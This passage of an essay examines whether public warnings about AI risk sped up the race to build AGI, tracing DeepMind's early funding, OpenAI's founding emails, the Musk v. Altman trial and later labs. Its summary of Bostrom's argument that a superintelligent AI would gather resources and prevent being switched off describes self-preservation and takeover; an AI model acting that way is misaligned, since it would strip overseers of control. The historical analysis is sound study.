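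Thiel was a strong chess player, so Hassabis opened with chess. According to Mallaby, he told Thiel that the game is all about the balance between the bishop and the knight, and didn't mention his company. Thiel was interested and invited him to his house the next day, where Hassabis made his pitch. Thiel agreed to invest about $2 million for half of the company, which Mallaby considers a derisively small sum. Hodson puts the investment at £1.4 million out of a total of £2 million, and Torres puts it at $1.85 million, but all three describe Thiel as the crucial early backer.

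Mallaby says that Hassabis accepted these terms because "there was no plan B". Nobody else would fund an AI company whose first product was clearly more than a decade away. Hassabis already knew how hard it was to raise money in London. When he was seeking backers for Elixir, a man who called himself a venture capitalist took him to lunch, gave him far too much alcohol and offered him a job as a currency trader. If Mallaby is right about the lack of alternatives, the Summit led DeepMind to an investor it could not easily have found elsewhere. A later section on the whole race covers whether another investor would have turned up eventually.

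It is less clear what Yudkowsky did personally. Dai, again relying on the article he links to, reports that Yudkowsky introduced the founders to Thiel, but says he has been unable to find out why. In a half-joking tribute in 2023, Altman also credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding. Hodson and Mallaby, by contrast, describe Hassabis seeking Thiel out and winning him over. Perhaps Yudkowsky made the introduction and Hassabis then won Thiel over. The evidence for the introduction is therefore second-hand, and much weaker than the evidence that the conference was important.

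But the Summit was not clearly a warning. Torres says it covered both the promises and the perils of AGI. The titles Hodson lists include "The Mind and How to Build One" and "AI against Aging", and he thought the attendees "tended towards the messianic". Some attendees feared superintelligence, while others were eager for it.

Thiel seems to have been in the second group. At the 2009 Summit, he said his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, not that robots would rise up. He thought the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. He said this a year before he met Hassabis, so it doesn't directly explain the investment. But it is the nearest thing to a stated motive, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a warning frightened him into investing.

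Torres could reply that people who feared AGI still helped to run the conference where the deal began. That is a serious criticism of them, but it concerns their role in bringing would-be builders of AGI together with a billionaire who wanted it sooner. They could have published the same warnings without doing so.

### Tallinn and Musk

Jaan Tallinn, whom Yudkowsky's blog posts had alarmed, is a better example of an investor whom a warning may have moved. Torres dates Tallinn's investment in DeepMind to 2011 but gives no reason for it. He might have wanted a say in how carefully the company worked, a good return, or both. If he wanted influence over safety, a warning brought DeepMind money. His later support for safety work makes that motive plausible, but this is an inference. DeepMind already existed and had Thiel's backing when Tallinn invested, so he may have helped it grow but didn't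 create it.

Elon Musk met Hassabis because Thiel had funded both of them. In Mallaby's account, Musk said his project was the most important in science, since humans could go to Mars if anything went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that if his AI wanted to follow Musk to Mars, it would build its own rocket. After a long silence, Musk said, "I think I want to do AI, too." He tried to buy DeepMind, but Hassabis turned him down, pointing out that Musk didn't have the computing power DeepMind needed.

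Musk's conversation with Hassabis is the clearest case in the story of someone hearing that AI was dangerous and wanting to build it. But the evidence is a biographer's retelling, years later, of a private conversation, and a remark to one rich man is not a public warning. Mallaby also suggests that Musk was interested because he wanted to be the dominant industrialist of the century. An alarming remark could have appealed to that ambition by making him think that somebody else's project might matter more than his. Musk's failure to buy DeepMind was part of the background to OpenAI, but the conversation can't explain the founding of DeepMind, which already existed.

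### The plan to build Friendly AI first

Besides publishing warnings and running a conference, Yudkowsky's institute planned for many years to build a "Friendly AI", meaning a superintelligence whose goals would remain good for humanity. In a video first posted online in 2011, Yudkowsky said his job was to work out how to build one and then build it. In his post, Dai argues that the plan was bad even given what people knew at the time.

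He gives five reasons. First, the institute would have built its own novel and controversial theory of ethics into the machine. Second, a small team could never have been confident that it had found every hidden safety problem, so it would either never have dared to switch the system on, which made the plan pointless, or have done so recklessly. Third, if the plan had worked, a handful of people would have held enough power to alter or destroy the world. Fourth, most of humanity, if informed, would not have trusted them with that power. Fifth, anyone could have foreseen that the plan would draw competitors into the race, including DeepMind and OpenAI, and it left people who wanted a pause struggling for attention and money.

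Only the last reason concerns acceleration, and there Dai blames the plan, not the warnings. In 2004 he had urged the institute to put more resources into publicising the dangers of unsafe AI, as well as exploring other approaches such as improving human intelligence, so it is a misreading to cite him as a critic of warnings.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that Dai was conflating two decisions: whether to try to build Friendly AI, and whether to give talks and introduce people to investors. Yudkowsky could have done either without the other. The introduction to Thiel falls under the second decision. The talk in 2000 does not fit either very well, because Yudkowsky did not yet believe in the risk. Byrnes doubted that the plan to build Friendly AI did much to speed up the race. He said he would be surprised if Hassabis had founded DeepMind partly to beat the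 institute to superintelligence, and guessed that Hassabis saw the institute as a safety group with no prospect of building powerful AI. DeepMind's research also went in a very different technical direction.

Byrnes described his comment as about 75 per cent his honest opinion and 25 per cent devil's advocacy, and said he hadn't been around at the time. But the rest of the evidence supports him on this point. Hassabis spent more than a decade preparing to build AI, for reasons unrelated to a small institute in California. Nothing in Hodson's or Mallaby's accounts suggests that he thought of the institute as a competitor.

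Byrnes still thought there was a strong case, at first glance, that the outreach had brought superintelligence closer by loudly drawing attention to it. But he thought it had also helped to create the field of AI safety, and he had mixed feelings about the overall result. Separating the outreach from the plan therefore doesn't settle whether public warnings accelerate the race.

His reply also doesn't address the other half of Dai's fifth objection. If the best-known people worried about superintelligence were proposing to build it themselves, they were badly placed to ask everyone else to stop. Their example could also have encouraged founders to think that the responsible response to a dangerous technology was to build it first and more carefully. Torres similarly argues that many doomers expected somebody to build AGI eventually and decided that it might as well be them.

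Mallaby says every early laboratory began with people insisting that they mustn't destroy humanity. That fits the idea that Yudkowsky's plan served as a model, but founders could also have reached the same conclusion by themselves. Hassabis, at least, had another precedent in mind. He told Mallaby that DeepMind's first office was in the perfect place, near the crossing where the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, because "we are the new Manhattan Project".

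Some people who replied to Dai questioned whether the institute had really intended to build such a system. One commenter, who had spent years around its researchers, remembered a strategy of doing technical safety research, building up a field and improving the judgement of people who would make the important decisions. Dai replied that he was mainly describing an earlier period, and that different people at the institute had different plans. He also cited a 2013 remark by its then director that Yudkowsky usually spoke of the institute, or a functional equivalent, creating Friendly AI. The remark and the video make it fairly clear that Yudkowsky held the plan around the time of DeepMind's founding, but they don't show that DeepMind's founders copied it.

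### Legg's own verdict

Patel asked Legg whether DeepMind had done more to advance AI safety or to make AI more capable. Legg said it was hard to judge. Patel then asked where AI would have been without the company. Legg replied, "I think we have accelerated capabilities", and added that the alternatives were difficult to assess.

In The Cognitive Revolution's recording, he said that DeepMind's victory at Go had changed some people's minds about AI, and that the company had once been able to take on larger projects than most academic groups. But it had nothing to do with ImageNet, an image-recognition project that he thought had been very influential in attracting investment. He said that good ideas were often "in the air", and that researchers about to publish a result sometimes found that someone else had a very similar one. He concluded that DeepMind had perhaps sped things up a bit, but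 that many of the same advances would have happened soon anyway.

Legg argued that DeepMind had made the fringe subject of AGI safety more respectable, because people might take it more seriously if they saw a researcher at a successful AI company working on it. He said that DeepMind had always had a safety group, but he also recalled making his first safety hire in about 2013, roughly three years after the company began. The recruit agreed to work on safety only part-time, because he feared that giving up capabilities research would damage his career. So for its first few years, the company's safety work must have depended largely on Legg himself.

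The founders sought safeguards when they sold DeepMind to Google. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the two companies had signed an agreement giving an ethics board control of any future AGI technology. According to another source, all three founders sat on the board. They may have wanted it because they feared what AGI could do, but it also helped Hassabis protect the independence from Google that he had wanted from the start.

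Legg's admission that DeepMind accelerated capabilities is somewhat credible, because it is awkward for someone who says he has long worried about AGI. His belief that much of the progress would have happened anyway is more convenient for him, and he acknowledged that he has no good way to check it.

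## Did fear of AI lead to the founding of OpenAI and later companies?

On 3 February 2023, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He added that Eliezer Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when few people took AGI seriously, and "was critical in the decision to start openai" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). In a follow-up, Altman suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

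Altman was in a better position to know some of his claims than others. His ranking of Yudkowsky is only his opinion, and it puts a writer ahead of the engineers who made large models work. Altman had no part in DeepMind's first funding round, although The Spectator's *The end is nigh* and Keach Hagey's *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (2025) also credit Yudkowsky with a role in introducing the founders to their first backer. Altman did know first-hand about his own interest in AGI and his decision to start OpenAI. But he wrote that Yudkowsky had made people interested in AGI, not afraid of it, and Yudkowsky had promoted AGI before he warned against it.

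Altman also had reasons to say all this in public. Yudkowsky had been attacking companies like his, and Smoking Robot read the post as Altman's retaliation. If OpenAI owed its existence to Yudkowsky, he would find it harder to criticise the company, and OpenAI could claim to have come from the people most worried about safety. Altman gave Elon Musk similar credit that month. On 18 February he texted Musk, "i dont think openai would have happened without you", according to *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) from Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that publishes messages from court records. Both men could have been necessary to OpenAI's founding, but Altman was asking Musk to stop attacking the company. Nine days earlier he had asked whether it would be a good idea to "tweet something nice about Elon", so he evidently thought public praise could be useful.

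Yudkowsky gave his own version in an interview with the podcast *Bankless* later in February 2023. He recalled a conference about the dangers of AI that Musk had attended, where he had hoped that powerful people were finally noticing the problem. He said the result was OpenAI, which he considered close to the worst possible response. He had also complained that Musk wrecked emerging cooperation by making the question who would own the dangerous machine. Yudkowsky rejected the compliment, but he didn't deny that concern about AI had helped to produce the company. He thought the founders had heard the warning and drawn the wrong conclusion.

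### What the founders believed before OpenAI

In *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, Bostrom argued that an AI far more capable than people would have reason to gather resources and prevent anyone from switching it off, whatever its final goal. He also argued that the first project to build one might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to shape the whole future. A reader could conclude that nobody should build such an AI until they knew how to control it, or that it mattered enormously who built it first. Bostrom discussed the danger of a race and proposed that superintelligence be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, a principle that closely resembles the mission OpenAI later adopted.

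Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon". Pastis (2023) recalled the line in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’* when Musk started his own AI company. But before the book appeared, Musk already knew Hassabis, had invested in DeepMind and had tried to buy it. The book can't have been the origin of his fear, though it may have strengthened it or given him better arguments for it.

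Musk at first funded research into preventing the danger from AI. In January 2015, he and DeepMind's founders attended a private conference on the future of AI that the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico. Yudkowsky later remembered the conference with disappointment. The institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and Musk gave the institute $10 million to pay for some of that research. If Musk's involvement in AI had ended there, it would be a clear example of a warning that led to safety work.

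Altman's interest in AGI was also older than the book. In February 2014, five months before *Superintelligence* appeared, he wrote excitedly on his blog that AGI might work, and that if it did, it would be the biggest development in technology ever. In February 2015 he wrote about the threat to humanity's survival and called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject. So the book seems to have affected how dangerous he thought AGI was more than whether he thought it was important. The timing doesn't rule out influence from Yudkowsky, who had been writing about AGI for well over a decade. The people Altman thanked for reading drafts of his two posts on machine intelligence also included Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Yudkowsky's institute, as well as Holden Karnofsky and Dario Amodei.

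In the second of those posts, Altman called on governments to regulate the technology. Ideally, he thought, regulation would slow the bad developers and help the good ones go faster, because so much depended on the first superhuman system. He already assumed that some developers deserved to be ahead. Someone with that view who ran a large start-up investor, as Altman then did at Y Combinator, could easily conclude that he should back one of the good developers himself.

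### "Someone other than Google"

Altman reached that point within three months. On 25 May 2015 he emailed Musk to say he had been thinking about "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI" and thought the answer was "almost definitely not" (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed that Y Combinator start "a Manhattan Project for AI", which he thought could recruit many of the top 50 people in the field. A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would earn the sort of money they might make at a start-up.

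Altman's fear is evident in the first sentence of his email, since people don't wonder whether to stop something they are simply looking forward to. He then argued that somebody would build AI anyway. For the imaginary investor, that argument cancelled out the danger only if the rival was certain to go ahead, but Altman wrote only "almost definitely". He then named the rival and spent the rest of the email on recruitment and pay. A month later, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), he told Musk that the mission would be to create "the first general AI" and that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and Musk replied, "Agree on all."

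Altman had been working on a public letter calling for AI regulation. In that second email, he suggested waiting until the laboratory was under way to release it, along with a message about the constraints the world needed. He suspected that more people would support the letter once it was out. Waiting may have been a reasonable tactic, but it meant that he planned to ask for limits only after he had started building.

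OpenAI's founders feared that Google would be careless with AI, and also that it would succeed and gain power over everyone else. At the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk testified that Google's co-founder Larry Page did not care enough about AI safety and had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026, *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*). Fortune (2026) described Musk as tracing the whole story of OpenAI to that insult. Musk expressed the second fear in November 2015, when he proposed calling the new laboratory "Freemind" to contrast it with what he saw as DeepMind's plan for one ring to rule them all.

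These fears justify different responses. If the owner of an AGI can control it, it matters a great deal who owns it, and a second laboratory with better intentions might help, but if nobody can control it, a second laboratory is another place where the disaster could begin. Yudkowsky warned mainly about an AGI that nobody could control. The founders' emails are mostly about ownership, which supports his complaint that they had changed the subject.

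Musk did connect the project to his fear of extinction. In the same exchange in November 2015, he told Altman he would give it whatever time was useful, even if his other companies suffered. If he really believed that AI was potentially the greatest near-term threat to humanity's existence, he wrote, "then action should follow belief". This is the strongest evidence that alarm about AI helped to start OpenAI, because Musk was writing privately, before any lawsuit or quarrel over ownership, and explaining why he would make a sacrifice. It is still hard to say how much of that alarm came from other people's public warnings, because he had also talked privately with Hassabis and Page and had seen DeepMind's progress as an investor.

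Altman also heard about DeepMind's progress, and Hagey's account of the period includes conversations about it between him and Thiel. This news about a competitor could have moved Altman to act even if Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written nothing. It also links the early writers on AI risk to OpenAI indirectly. If their conference helped DeepMind get started, and OpenAI's founders acted because DeepMind and its new owner were ahead, the conference contributed to OpenAI's founding without making anyone afraid of AI.

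OpenAI announced its launch on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company that would advance AI in whatever way was most likely to benefit humanity. In the announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that human-level AI could do great damage if people built or used it badly, but gave as much weight to its benefits. It argued that when such AI came within reach, the world would need a leading research institution willing to put the good of all ahead of its own interests.

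Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent", so the release's wording is better evidence of what he thought would appeal to researchers than of why he founded the company. He also insisted on announcing a $1 billion funding commitment instead of $100 million, because the smaller figure would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. Safety appealed to recruits, as did openness and the chance to work at a serious competitor to Google.

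Three weeks later, on 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the published email warned Musk that giving away AI research might make the world more dangerous, and pointed him to an essay on the subject. Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, the scientist OpenAI had just hired from Google, replied that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, but that until then sharing everything was the right strategy, at least "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered, "Yup." They understood the objection and changed their plans for when to stop sharing their research, but they still intended to build AI.

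### What the trial added

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning its charitable mission, and a jury in Oakland, California, heard the case in April and May 2026. Earlier filings had already made some of the founding emails public, including the one of 25 May 2015. The trial added new documents and sworn testimony.

Musk and OpenAI each had reason to describe 2015 to the jury in a way that helped their case. Musk needed jurors to believe he had funded a charity for humanity's sake. He testified that he had "extreme concerns" about AI, which might make everyone prosperous but "could also kill us all", and that he had wanted a non-profit counterpoint to Google. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported pre-trial evidence that he and Altman had agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook would. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, who needed the jury to see Musk as a frustrated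 competitor, said Musk had turned up every few weeks and "occasionally yelled at people for not moving fast enough".

Altman testified that he and the other founders started OpenAI partly because they thought no one person should be in charge of AGI, according to Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*. He also said he almost didn't start it because Google seemed so far ahead, though in May 2015 Google's lead had been his reason for acting. Both may be true, since a strong rival can make a project seem both urgent and hopeless. But his testimony makes Musk's support look more important, because a billionaire's promise of money might persuade someone who thinks he is too far behind. If Musk's promise persuaded Altman, Musk's fear may have mattered more to the founding of OpenAI than Altman's.

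After OpenAI's founding, the emails that The Verge reported on are increasingly about speed. In April 2016 Musk told the head of the chip maker Nvidia that OpenAI wanted to develop safe AGI and was "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions". By December he was worried that DeepMind was moving very fast and that OpenAI would not catch up. He thought making OpenAI a non-profit might have been a mistake because the "sense of urgency is not as high". In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on a path to certain failure relative to Google. At the end of that year, in an exchange from Internal Tech Emails' *Musk v. Altman begins*, he put its chance of being relevant without a dramatic change at zero and told Altman that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

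Musk kept warning the public while this went on. In July 2017 he urged a meeting of American state governors to regulate AI before it was too late. Gregory reports in *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence* that less than a week earlier, Sutskever had emailed Musk a plan for how OpenAI could win, which included the advice to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". A firm can consistently want rules for everyone while trying to win under the present ones, and the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues explains why a racing firm might sincerely want both. Musk's warnings are therefore poor evidence that he was holding back.

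In September 2017, Musk's co-founders Sutskever and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, used the argument for OpenAI against him. They wrote to him that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that he himself feared Hassabis might create one, so it would be a bad idea to set up a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. They also asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?", and how it connected to his political goals. They had worked with Altman for nearly two years and were still unsure what he wanted, so outsiders should be cautious about deciding whether he acted from fear or ambition.

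The trial also made public an email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. Altman wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do so before Stability AI, the company behind a popular image generator, or anyone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

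In the 2022 email, Altman proposed releasing a capable language model that anyone with a decent computer could run, before a competitor did, which is the kind of thing companies do to protect a lead. A charitable reader could also find a safety argument in this, since a field with fewer competitors may be less hurried. OpenAI released no such model until 2025. The email is weak evidence of why Altman helped found the company seven years earlier, but it shows that by 2022 he was thinking about how to keep out other labs. Some of their founders might have justified their work to themselves with the same argument he gave Musk in 2015.

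The jurors took less than two hours to side with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). They found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether the company had betrayed its mission or what that mission had really been. Musk has said he will appeal.

The evidence that fear of AI motivated Musk is fairly good. He was afraid of AI, and he gave that as a reason for putting in money and time. The evidence for Altman is weaker. He was excited about AGI before he wrote about its dangers, and in his emails he moves quickly from the danger to the plan. Fear gave him a cause he shared with a rich backer, a non-profit structure that suited the cause, and something to offer researchers whom Google could pay more. If nobody had warned about AI, he might still have wanted to build AGI, but he would have found it harder to recruit Musk.

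### Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Three later companies had founders who were worried about AI, and all of those founders had fallen out with OpenAI or its leader.

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. Dario had led research at OpenAI and had been writing about AI accidents since at least 2016, so his concern predated the split. But the split also involved a struggle over who should run OpenAI. Willison quotes a New York Times report, based on three people familiar with the events, that a senior scientist and other researchers asked OpenAI's board to push Altman out and left when they failed. Musk similarly told The Economist in July 2026 that those who left had lost trust in Altman's leadership.

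Sutskever's departure followed the same course more publicly. He played a major part in the board's brief removal of Altman in November 2023, and testified at the trial that he had spent months gathering evidence against him. He left in May 2024. The next month he and two partners announced Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only goal and product would be a safe superintelligence, and which would sell nothing until it had built one. They promised to improve the technology as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Without customers, the company faces less pressure to release products early, but it is still another team trying to build superintelligence quickly.

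Ambitious people often leave technology companies to start competitors without any thought of human extinction, so fear isn't needed to explain these departures. But fear may have made the disagreements harder to live with. An employee who distrusts the head of an ordinary software firm can find another job and forget about him. If she believes the firm will soon build something that could decide humanity's future, she will find it much harder to leave him in charge of it. Warnings can therefore lead to more competitors without making anyone more interested in AI, because people who believe the warnings care more about who is in charge.

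Musk's own company, xAI, is the hardest to explain by concern for safety alone. In March 2023, he signed the open letter asking laboratories to pause. Nevada company records show that he had incorporated xAI on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter appeared, and he announced it in July. OpenAI had good reason to embarrass him, but the timeline it published during the lawsuit also dates his start of xAI to March.

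Musk's new company had nothing nearly as powerful as GPT-4, the letter's threshold, so it could have spent the six months catching up. His critics understandably suspected that this was why he supported the pause. He may also have wanted a pause, doubted he would get one, and prepared for failure. Because the laboratories didn't pause, he would have acted the same way in the spring of 2023 under either explanation. His reason for entering the race was much the same as Altman's in 2015. Paige Hagy (2023) reported in *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* that the two men were competing to build superintelligence while agreeing that AI could wipe out humanity.

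Three years later Musk said he regretted the result. He told The Economist that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had sped up a race he had hoped to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). MyJoyOnline reported that he said in the same interview, "It just seems like all roads lead to acceleration of AI," and that one could either be sad about it or "join the club". The admission is awkward for him because he takes so much credit for creating OpenAI. But his second remark also excuses him, since it implies that founding OpenAI did no harm because AI would have accelerated anyway.

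### The case for a careful company

People who found AI companies in the name of safety have arguments besides the claim that powerful AI is inevitable. Anthropic set out the fullest version in *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023. It argued there that some dangers may appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need access to those models to study and fix them, and the models are extremely expensive to build. A company that builds them can also test safeguards in real products, and governments and competitors are more likely to listen to it. If powerful AI is coming soon anyway, careless companies may be the only ones building the most capable models unless a careful company does too.

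Anthropic also says it held back the first version of its Claude model, which it had trained by the spring of 2022, and used it for safety research instead. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and set off the rush that followed. A company interested only in being first would probably have released its own chatbot. But this restraint lasted less than a year. Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023, and in July 2026 Musk called the company "obviously currently the leader in AI", according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026).

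The main objection is that each new company also changes how the others behave. Suppose the chance of disaster is 30 per cent if an existing developer builds AGI first and 10 per cent if a careful newcomer does, and the newcomer has a one in five chance of finishing first. If the others don't change their behaviour, the newcomer's entry lowers the overall risk from 30 per cent to 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 26 per cent. But if the extra competition makes the others hurry and their risk rises to 35 per cent, the overall risk returns to 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 35 = 30 per cent. If their risk rises any further, the newcomer's entry increases the overall risk, even though the newcomer is more careful than its rivals.

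If the newcomer has an even chance of winning, the others' risk would have to reach 50 per cent before its entry did net harm. The defence is therefore much stronger for a company near the front than for one far behind, which gives a careful company a respectable reason to go faster. A careful company could also do good without winning, if its safety methods spread and lowered the others' risk below 30 per cent. These figures are invented, and they leave out the possibility that AGI arrives earlier because one more company is working on it.

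Commercial pressure is a further difficulty for the founders' defence, which relies on them staying careful once they are rich, in debt to investors and slightly behind their competitors. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) argued that the founding principles of OpenAI and Anthropic were giving way to an arms race for market share. This makes it risky to predict how careful a company will be from the beliefs it started with, though it doesn't show that the founders were insincere.

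The argument for founding a careful company also has no obvious stopping point. Musk and Altman used it against Google, the Amodeis could use it against OpenAI, and Sutskever could use it again three years later. New founders need only believe that the technology is coming and that they are more trustworthy than the people already building it. More laboratories will mean more people who have inside knowledge and money and who distrust a former boss.

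## Would the race have started without the warnings?

If Musk is right that all roads lead to acceleration, companies would have raced to build powerful AI even if Bostrom and Yudkowsky had never published, and the warnings changed little except which companies took part. The history of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, gives his view a good deal of support.

### What was happening anyway

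Deep learning means training neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units, on large amounts of data. In 2012 a University of Toronto team trained a neural network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and it recognised images far better than any earlier program. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* traces the boom to that result. The team needed the ImageNet data, the neural networks that Geoffrey Hinton had championed for decades, and CUDA, which let programmers use Nvidia's graphics chips for other kinds of work.

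Writing about AI risk played no visible part in Hinton's early work or in making computing cheaper. Hinton was working on neural networks long before Yudkowsky's institute existed. Video gamers were already paying for faster graphics chips when Nvidia announced CUDA in 2006, so computing would have kept getting cheaper even if nobody had written about superintelligence. Hinton became one of the best-known people to warn about AI only in 2023, after his work had helped start the boom.

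Companies noticed the result at once. Hinton and two students, one of them Ilya Sutskever, formed a company with no product and no other employees. BestHub's *How Baidu Almost Snagged Hinton*, which draws on Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, lists Google, Microsoft, DeepMind and the Chinese company Baidu as the bidders for it in 2012. Google bought it for $44 million. Of the four, only DeepMind, then a two-year-old start-up, had any known connection with the early writers on AI risk. Without DeepMind, three far richer companies would still have been bidding.

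Google had also started its own deep learning team, Google Brain, in 2011, three years before it bought DeepMind. Andrew Ng, one of the team's founders, had once thought that nobody could build a machine that thinks like a person. According to the website History of Data Science, he changed his mind in 2006 when he came across a theory that human intelligence comes from a single algorithm. So an idea about the brain led Ng to take up an ambition close to AGI. In *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, Dean and Ng (2012) publicly gave a more practical reason for building large networks, which was that speech recognition, translation and image labelling still made too many mistakes.

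The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models, also came from practical work. According to freeCodeCamp, the eight Google researchers who invented it were trying to improve Google Translate. Older networks processed a sentence one word at a time, which made it hard to divide the work among many chips. A transformer can process a whole passage at once, so developers could train much larger models. Nothing in this account suggests that the inventors were trying to build AGI or to stop somebody else from building it.

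By then the industry was already spending heavily. The Economist's *Million-Dollar Babies* reported that technology giants including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu had spent about $8.5 billion on AI deals in a year. That year was apparently 2015, when OpenAI had barely begun and DeepMind's program had not yet beaten one of the world's best Go players. DeepMind's first funding round, by comparison, had raised about £2 million.

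### Why a small group could still have mattered

All this explains why companies would compete to build better translation and photo search, but not why any of them would try to build AGI. Most computer scientists had long found even neural networks "vaguely disreputable, even mystical," according to The New York Times' *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016), and AGI was a stranger goal still. Fortune (2016) reported that Google Brain had created over 1,000 deep learning projects, many of them for existing products. A company with that many uses for a technology has no pressing reason to spend heavily on one enormous model with no particular use. If few people wanted to build such a model, those who did could have made a large difference.

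Their money may have mattered most at the start. By Mallaby's account, Hassabis had nobody to turn to except Thiel in 2010. By the end of 2012, four companies were bidding for three people with no product. Hassabis could probably have found another backer by then, so Thiel's investment may have gained DeepMind two or three years. That assumes Hassabis would have kept looking. He might have taken a job at Google instead, leaving Musk and Altman with no DeepMind to worry about.

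A company that is willing to spend more can also build a model sooner. Suppose the price of computing halves every two years, and one company will spend eight times as much as its rivals on an experimental model. The price must halve three times before the rivals can afford the same model, so the company is six years ahead. If it will spend only twice as much, it is two years ahead. These figures are invented, but they show why falling prices don't fully explain when large language models arrived. Cheaper chips would eventually have let an ordinary research department train one, but the date depends on how much somebody was prepared to risk.

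OpenAI was prepared to risk a lot. It made GPT-3, published in May 2020, mainly by training a familiar kind of model with far more computing power. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* found that DeepMind had produced a better model, Gopher, within seven months, and that Meta, which was trying to copy GPT-3, took 23 months to match it.

The seven-month gap between OpenAI and DeepMind is very weak evidence of what would have happened without Yudkowsky's circle. The gap looks short, and DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models before GPT-3 appeared, but DeepMind's early funding also came through that circle. Without it, both companies could have been missing or late. Meta's 23-month lag isn't a good substitute, because Meta already knew from GPT-3 that the approach worked.

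### Google's response to ChatGPT

Google's behaviour after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 is the best available test of how much one company could hurry another. Google had the money, DeepMind and the transformer, which its own researchers had invented, but no public chatbot. Within about three weeks its managers had declared a "code red", and they moved teams onto building and releasing AI products, according to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*. ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search* reported that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, brought Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, into several meetings about speeding up the work.

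Google was alarmed because a rival's product threatened its search engine, which is enough to explain its hurry without any warning about extinction. If warnings contributed, they did so earlier, by helping to create OpenAI. Concern about safety also contributed to the product itself. OpenAI made its chatbot usable with a technique in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Shane Legg were among the researchers who had developed it by 2017, partly to make AI do what people want.

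Pichai later suggested that ChatGPT had made only a small difference to Google's timing. In 2025 he said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*). He explained that Google's chatbot still had a lot of problems and that people would not have accepted it from Google.

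Pichai may have underestimated the delay. Saying that Google was nearly ready is more comfortable for him than saying it had failed to see the opportunity. Google also introduced its first Gemini model a year after ChatGPT, and then had to apologise for historically inaccurate pictures. Its search summaries included advice to eat glue and rocks. If Google could not fix such faults in more than a year of hurrying, it might have needed much longer than a few months to reach the standard he described.

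His explanation is better evidence that ChatGPT made Google less careful. Google had held back a product because of its faults, but after ChatGPT it released products that still had serious faults. It is harder to tell whether this also brought AGI closer. Research would have continued inside the laboratories while the chatbots stayed private, so releasing one six months early would not necessarily bring AGI forward by six months. But ChatGPT's success attracted money and engineers, which could then speed up the research.

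By December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 was doing so well that Altman declared a "code red" of his own and, as Goldman reported, postponed OpenAI's advertising plans to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Competition for customers was by then enough to keep the race going, whatever had started it.

### How many years?

Nobody has published a rigorous estimate of the years that the warnings gained or lost. The most careful related work concerns GPT-3 alone. The project that compared GPT-3 with its rivals also asked when experts would have expected such a model, and averaged three answers:

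- The average trend in the computing power used for training pointed to June 2022, 25 months after GPT-3's real date.
- The most ambitious models tend to be well above the average, and allowing for this reduced the gap to 2 months.
- A researcher's offhand remark that GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories along by about a year suggested 12 months.

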